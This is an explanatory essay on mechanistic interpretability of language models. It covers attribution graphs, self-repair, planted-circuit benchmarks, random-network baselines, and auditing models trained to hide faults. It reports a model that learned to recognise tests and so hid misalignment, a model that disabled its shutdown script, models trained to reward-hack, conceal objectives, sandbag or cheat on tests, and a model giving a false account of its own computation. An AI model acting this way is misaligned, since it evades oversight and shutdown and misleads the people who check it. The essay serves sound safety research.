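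*Calibrated concept profiles* takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis for language models. It proposes that anyone who reads neurons should state in advance which inputs they are using, in what unit they measure the response, and how small a difference they can detect. Before counting a neuron's jobs, they would also have to decide what counts as a job. The "John" neuron has two jobs if a job is whatever makes the neuron fire, but only one if a job is what the neuron adds to the output.

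## A large language model studied as biologists study an organism

Knowing what the "John" neuron adds to the output does not explain how the contributions of many neurons combine into an answer. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic tried to trace whole routes from question to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released five months earlier. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method.

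### Why "biology"

The title refers to a similarity between evolution and training. Evolution follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms, and Lindsey and colleagues think the short algorithms that train language models likewise produce intricate mechanisms. They compare their tools to the microscope, the features they look for to cells, and the connections between features to a wiring diagram of the brain. They warn against taking the comparison with cells literally, because the idea of a feature is still vague, unlike that of a cell.

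They also follow biologists in describing particular cases before there is a general theory. They intend each case study to prove that some mechanism operates in some context, and make no claim about how common it is.

The team wanted to start by assuming as little as possible about what they would find, since training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. This is close to working from structure to function, which did badly on the 6502 chip.

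### A replacement made of features

The team believed that superposition had made most of the model's neurons polysemantic, so they did not trace neurons. Instead, they trained a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Let **x**<sub>ℓ</sub> be the contents of the residual stream when it reaches layer ℓ. The activations of that layer's features are

**a**<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(*E*<sub>ℓ</sub>**x**<sub>ℓ</sub>)

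where *E*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero and leaves the rest alone. The imitation of the layer's output is

**ŷ**<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> *D*<sub>k→ℓ</sub>**a**<sub>k</sub>

The sum runs over all layers up to ℓ, so a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The team therefore call this a cross-layer transcoder. Training reduces both the squared difference between **ŷ**<sub>ℓ</sub> and the real output and a penalty that grows as more features are active. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

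The imitation is imperfect, so the team built a corrected version for each prompt. At every point, they added the missing amount as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the attention patterns (which tokens each head draws on) from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

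### Attribution graphs

With the attention patterns fixed, each active feature's effect on a later one is simply its activation multiplied by a weight:

*A*<sub>s→t</sub> = *a*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s→t</sub>

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature, and −0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.0, and a researcher can trace every part of it to a feature except the −0.3. An attribution graph shows all these effects for one prompt, with features as nodes and effects as arrows.

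Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team pruned the graphs. They converted each node's incoming effects into shares that add up to 1, put the shares in a matrix *A*, and added up the paths of every length:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

If "Dallas" supplies 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50 per cent of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If "Dallas" also supplies 10 per cent of the input to "say Austin" directly, its total influence is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The team kept the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and reduced the share of the behaviour that the graph explained by 20 per cent. They then grouped features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

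A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team changed the strength of a group of features in Haiku itself and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained the two-step route. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital, and both groups activated features for saying "Austin".

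When the team inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Features for places that are not US states had to be applied more strongly to have the same effect.

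The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use reasoning and recall at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Uri Alon, whose team measured adaptation in *E. coli*, catalogued this pattern in living cells as a coherent feed-forward loop. The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on it.

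Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The team held the model's MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer had to respond as the graph predicted. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the final answer. They also set the features to negative values that never occur in normal use, which raises the same doubt as forcing a transistor to stay on. To avoid interpreting the results to fit their hopes, they settled how to label and group the features before running the tests.

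There is more reason to doubt the direct connections than the two-step route. In another example, a transcoder trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into a single step. Researchers have since built a small logical network whose mechanism they knew, and found that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a real chain of steps with a sum of single steps, partly because doing so lowers the penalty on active features. So a graph of this kind is more likely to omit a real step than to include a false one, and part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin may come from the method.

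### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is easier to study because there are only 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so the team could record each feature's activity on every one. They found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. In the first, which is approximate, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which deals only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

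When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the approximate route was mostly unaffected and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, which fits the account well. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 expected if both ended in 6. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

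They can also explain why the model needs an intermediate feature for "6 plus 9". Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If *z*(*a*, *b*) is that input, then

*z*(1, 4) + *z*(2, 3) = *z*(1, 3) + *z*(2, 4)

A feature that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would have to be active for both problems on the left and neither on the right. That is impossible, because if both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The model therefore has to look up particular combinations first. This result is similar to the integral-feedback theorem for chemotaxis, though more modest. In both cases, we can derive something about the inside of a system from what it does and the kind of parts it has.

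The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in texts unrelated to arithmetic lessons. In one text, the model had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the correct year, 1995, ends in 5. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998.

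The team then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this exchange contained the same two routes as before and showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because training rewarded right answers, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

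### Planning a rhyme

The poem study is the team's best argument for looking without a hypothesis. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

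Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The same change at any other token had no effect. When the team inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words. The team accept that simpler tools can test for planning once somebody suspects it, but they think suspecting it is the hard part. They say many of their findings surprised them, though they did not write down their expectations beforehand. The chip study supports their view that it is hard to know what to test for, although Haiku's features are easier to interpret than transistors because many of the features correspond to words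 and ideas that people already have.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the team describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They used their own judgement to decide when they had learned something, so another team might report a different success rate.

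The replacement only approximates the original model. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The reconstruction error, the part of the MLP layers' activity that the features failed to reproduce, was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. When the team altered the original and the corrected replacement in the same way, the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but became less similar with each further layer.

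The error can be large enough to prevent any explanation. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not tell how the model recognised the request as harmful.

The method's largest omission is how attention patterns arise, since it copies them from the original model. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. Induction heads produce this behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had explained them four years earlier, so in this respect the newer method explains less than the older one. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model output B because of a feature for the correct answer, but not how the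 model determined which answer was correct.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. By default, Haiku activates features for being unable to answer a question, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone when only the name is familiar, a researcher has to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive. The team found this circuit by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented Michael Batkin, so they had to know roughly what they were looking for.

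The features may not be the right units either. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Even for addition, the team mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. They corrected the labels only when they looked at all 10,000 problems, a check that few other subjects allow.

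Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with this method should only slightly reduce suspicion that one exists.

### Removing a part and editing a fact

The team inhibited features and traced the effects through the model, rather than only removing a part to see what stopped working. Two results from 2023 help explain why researchers had become less interested in the simpler experiment.

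In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts. A later layer often compensated, which reduced the damage to the answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the word the model is most likely to say.

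The second finding can produce the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two components add 4 and 2 to the score for "Austin", and a late layer subtracts half of whatever total it receives. The final score is 6 − 3 = 3. Without the first component, it is 2 − 1 = 1. The score falls by only 2, although the component contributed 4, because the late layer subtracts less. No spare component has taken over. Haiku has features that seem to work in a similar way. They are active just before a particular word and make that word less likely, and Lindsey and colleagues guess that they regulate the model's confidence.

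Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), then found compensation for ablations in several families of models and on ordinary text. It was partial and erratic, and on some prompts it overcorrected. They traced part of it to neurons that stop suppressing a word, and part to the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Neither is a backup in the way a spare brain circuit is. As with a bacterium, a part may still be important even if ablating it has little effect.

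The other result, on repair, comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which found that locating a fact in a model was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Researchers had located facts by corrupting the subject of a sentence (the "Space Needle" in a statement about Seattle, say) and then restoring one layer's activations at a time to see which brought back the answer. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the editor had located the fact.

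Later work suggests that the method used to locate facts was partly to blame. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited the components that look up a fact. These edits held up better when the question was reworded, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits to components chosen only by their effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap's results also fit this explanation, because a fact spread over many neurons is not stored in one place.

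### Features or neurons

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, soon replicated and extended Anthropic's attribution graph method. Free software now lets anyone draw these graphs for smaller open models in a web browser.

The most important follow-up work in 2026 cast doubt on the need for a replacement model. If Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues are right about neurons, researchers can trace them directly and do without the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their method can use neurons in place of features, but in their comparison, features reproduced the model substantially better than strongly active neurons did and were substantially easier to interpret. The 2026 studies used newer models and different measures, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. Tracing neurons would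 still not solve the problem of attention. Anthropic's team called cross-layer transcoders a stepping stone and never expected them to last.

### Should anyone try to understand the whole model?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular-addition network, announced that it had given up on complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act on their own. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest method first, and measures success on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal.

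Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the same case to argue for the change of course. A footnote concedes that the subtracted direction might include something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it would cause the behaviour that the test was supposed to reveal. The post describes this as unlikely, but knowing the mechanism would settle the question.

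The team had also spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a tactical error, because nobody knew what a given level of accuracy was good for. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and Anthropic's team claims the same use for its graphs.

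Sometimes simple methods are enough. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. To test this, they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. The test was important because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, as Haiku's was in the addition example.

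Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original goal. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was not speaking for the team there. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing occasional values. Each printout gives a little information, but a programmer who opens a proper debugger often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

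Gao argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this to mean there is much room to improve, though a sceptic could fairly conclude that the goal is far away.

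The evidence of progress comes from comparing two circuits. In 2022 researchers used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model, and they left out the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models they had trained to have very few connections. Gao guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. Until someone does this, the result is as much an example of building a system to be understood as of reverse engineering.

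One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable because an AI system absorbs much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of that in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, the commenter argued, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that might overturn it. The commenter had once hoped for strong but imperfect arguments, but had become less hopeful, partly because of self-repair. The comment is similar to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns, but adds that a partial explanation can be wrong as well as incomplete.

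Another commenter replied that if developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, they may only teach the model to hide the cause, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct it. I think this is the strongest reason for keeping the ambitious goal, because a better detector would run into the same difficulty.

Critics of DeepMind's new direction worried about its effect on science. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and says that some of the field should do it, but argues that too many researchers already prefer it. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how many researchers should do each kind of work, and both want to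 test claims about mechanisms in ways that could prove them wrong. On the results so far, the pragmatists have the better case for problems that developers need to solve this year. But their case depends partly on reverse engineering being slow, and it is getting faster. In the 2025 studies, people labelled and grouped features by hand, whereas Tigges and colleagues could leave much of the work on neurons to AI agents.

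### Biology or physics

Press reports that scientists now study AI "as a biological organism" go back to a January 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* summarizes that article and quotes Josh Batson, one of the leaders of Anthropic's work, as saying that the analysis is biological and "not like math or physics". Olah and colleagues had already compared features to cells in 2020, though Futurism presents the approach as the latest strategy. Futurism also compares the method to scanning a brain with MRI, which understates what it can do, because a scanner only records activity. Anthropic's team also changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California.

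Some researchers do not accept Batson's contrast and want to bring physics into the study of mechanisms too, whereas Simon and colleagues wanted a physics of training only. Gao's list of promising routes to full understanding includes singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why trained models generalise, and computational mechanics, which grew out of the physics of complex systems and might explain the shapes in which models represent their beliefs. By June 2026 there had been a workshop on statistical physics for ambitious interpretability.

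Researchers have described addition in language models in both styles, so the two can be compared directly. Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, a physicist, looked for a few quantities that would account for the whole computation. They found that models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only these quantities and discarded the rest of the activity, the models still did much of the arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a version of the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had proposed for modular addition.

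Ameisen and colleagues started from features and produced a long catalogue. In the 18-layer model alone, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. Many fit the Clock, as more or less precise versions of the same method. But a few important ones don't, such as features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which no combination of a few waves describes well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is much shorter and explains why so many features come in regular families. The catalogue includes the exceptions, which someone investigating why a model got a particular sum wrong might need. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether all the addition features fit into one geometric structure, in which case a few equations could replace most of the catalogue.

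## Networks whose answer is known: testing the methods of interpretability

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try new methods on processors first. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist now at New York University, proposed practising on artificial neural networks, which are closer to a brain. Interpretability researchers have since taken the idea further by testing their methods on networks they build around a known answer, or with nothing in them to find.

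### A closer stand-in for the brain

Lindsay argues that neuroscientists check whether an analysis is mathematically sound but seldom whether it leads to a correct account of a circuit. Complicated systems are "easy to find stories in", and a false story can be as satisfying as a true one. She wants to test tools such as tuning curves, measures of how similarly two systems represent the same stimuli, and dimensionality reduction, which summarises many neurons by a few combined signals, as matrix factorisation did with the chip's transistors. She leaves out studies of oscillations and local field potentials, which would be hard to reproduce properly in ordinary networks.

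These tools suit a network better than a chip because a network's units combine their inputs roughly as neurons do, and because it can learn tasks that animals also perform. Networks trained to recognise objects predict some of the activity in the visual cortex of primates. Lindsay requires only that the network satisfy the assumptions built into the tool, not that it work as a brain does. Neuroscientists already use the same analysis on two species without assuming that both solve a task in the same way.

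Lindsay also prefers a system that nobody understands yet, because people who know the answer may read it into their results. She grades analyses on four levels. From lowest to highest, the results are impossible to interpret, offer only a vague intuition, suggest a definite experiment, or correctly predict how that experiment turns out. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into components that follow the digit and components that follow the noise. If the analysis is right, deleting the noise components should make the network read digits better. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures.

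A confirmed prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because a wrong account can also lead to correct predictions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only five frequencies in their network's output scores, its performance improved. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both use such frequencies, so this result does not show which one the network used.

Lindsay's work includes a case where a popular tool gave a misleading result. Neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother neurons", which would fire only for one particular person or thing. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, her team found units in an image network that fired only for certain objects, but these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. The chip's transistors had likewise shown tuning to pixel brightness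 that was unrelated to their role, but the new result is harder to dismiss because the network is more like a brain than the chip is.

In 2023 Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau made the case again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. They asked what applying neuroscience's tools to networks would reveal, mainly about the tools themselves but also about networks and brains.

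### Programs turned into weights

To test their methods, interpretability researchers have mostly used networks whose workings they know in advance. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) turn a program into a transformer that runs it. They write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

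One of their programs calculates, at every position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given x, a, c, x, it first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the transformer, an MLP layer computes the marks and an attention head computes the averages. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, one for the marks, one for the averages and 12 for the input. Anyone can check whether a method for finding algorithms picks out this layer and head.

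Most of the weights in these networks are zero, and every variable in the program has its own part of the residual stream. Gradient descent does not produce networks this tidy. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that counts x's still worked with six dimensions. The compression discarded letters the program didn't need and let some less important variables share dimensions.

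Compression was less faithful to a sorting program, which counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number and moves the number to that position. The original network had a separate slot for each possible position. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, apparently because it stored the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training changed part of the planted mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

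### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe a way to train a network to implement a known program. They assign each step of the program to particular components of the network. During training, they copy a component's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's would under the same swap.

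As an invented example, a program adds two numbers and doubles the sum. For inputs 1 and 2, the sum is 3 and the output is 6. For inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 5. If the researchers copy the component assigned to the sum from the second run into the first, the network should output 10. If training penalizes only failures of this test, components outside the circuit can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the answer when an unassigned component is copied. In the example, the output must stay at 6. They trained each of their main networks until it passed both checks every time on a separate set of inputs.

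Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had compared the two methods mainly on circuits worked out by hand, and had found no significant difference. Edge attribution patching, another gradient method, did badly, but a variant of it did about as well as ACDC.

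The planting itself may have affected this ranking. Gradients in the benchmark's networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfection, and small gradients could put methods that depend on them at a disadvantage. The planted circuits may also not be entirely correct, since some components outside them affected the output when the researchers set components to zero instead of copying activations into them. However, many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

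Gupta and colleagues suggest that if a method fails on these small networks, each with one simple job, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. Like the argument from the chip to the brain, this assumes that a method always works better on a simpler system. But a gradient method might fail on the small networks and work on a larger network with ordinary gradients.

### Planted features

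The networks in InterpBench have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs on this data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

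When every feature was equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; one recovered 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

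An autoencoder can reproduce the data and still miss the features. Suppose the planted features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a data point is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. An autoencoder that has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce the point exactly as 5 times that direction. The penalty on active features is also lower than with the planted features, because this uses one feature instead of two.

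This supports the DeepMind team's regret at spending so much of 2024 on reproducing activations more accurately. But the planted features were random and independent of one another, and a language model's features probably are not. SynthSAEBench, another benchmark from 2026, includes correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder still, but note that nobody knows how to choose realistic correlations without arbitrary assumptions.

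### The dead salmon

A method should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual kind of analysis found active spots in its brain. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* that a typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, or small volumes of brain. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming active by accident, about 130 will. Investigators often ignored the standard statistical corrections for making many comparisons at once. With such a correction, the salmon showed no activity (*Trawling the brain*, Science News).

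A network with random weights is interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon in brain imaging. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the random and the original models. A separate language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge which words in a text activated the feature.

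In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest model. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks did well because they still treat each occurrence of a word such as "cat" in a similar way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat", and the description "the word cat" will be accurate.

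Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word *i*, the spread is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

The entropy of the words a feature responds to, measured in bits, is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and 2 for one that responds equally to four. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in random models most features still responded to one word or a few. A good average score for descriptions is therefore poor evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that they find nothing real. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in a similar way, so it would be useful to know how a random network would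 score on their test.

Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison with a trained language model and partly random autoencoders. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 for its feature descriptions, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and edited facts about as well. The rule still leaves room for learning, because a direction can satisfy it with a learned part 0.6 times its length. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the best single feature for a concept such as positive sentiment still identified it as well as before, perhaps because some of the 73,728 features will match any concept by luck.

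### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical remedy. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies. If *n* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *n*)/(*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well, *p* is about 0.01. If 30 do, *p* is about 0.31, and the result is no evidence that the method has found something the network learned.

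The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than chance. But probes on random copies of BERT did well enough that no layer passed. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A probe can succeed on a random network because the words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers do not destroy it.

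The last experiment tested whether a small model represents where places are. Before any layer had processed them, the learned vectors for the words in each place name were enough for a probe to account for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did better, clearly so by the last few layers. They therefore add some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

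The appropriate randomised copy depends on the claim. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest tests what the layers contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such comparisons as a low bar and non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

### Models trained to hide something

The planted answer can also be a fault in a model's behaviour, which is closer to what safety researchers want to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. In another exercise of this kind, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately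 underperformed.

Games of this kind are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it many more models to investigate. They chose 14 faults, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each fault into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated the fault or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all.

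The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the results for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
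| Making the suspect write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the suspect's answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. Five others use the internals, and their effect depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these five raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

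Internal tools did help in particular cases. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that needed no internal access.

Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better, so the comparison applies only to the tools as used by this agent.

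Some of the successes may also be due to luck. Flattery is common in language models, so an investigator with ten guesses will sometimes name it regardless of the evidence. One could measure how much luck contributes by auditing the original Llama model in the same way and counting how often each of the 14 faults appears among the guesses.

### Does success carry over?

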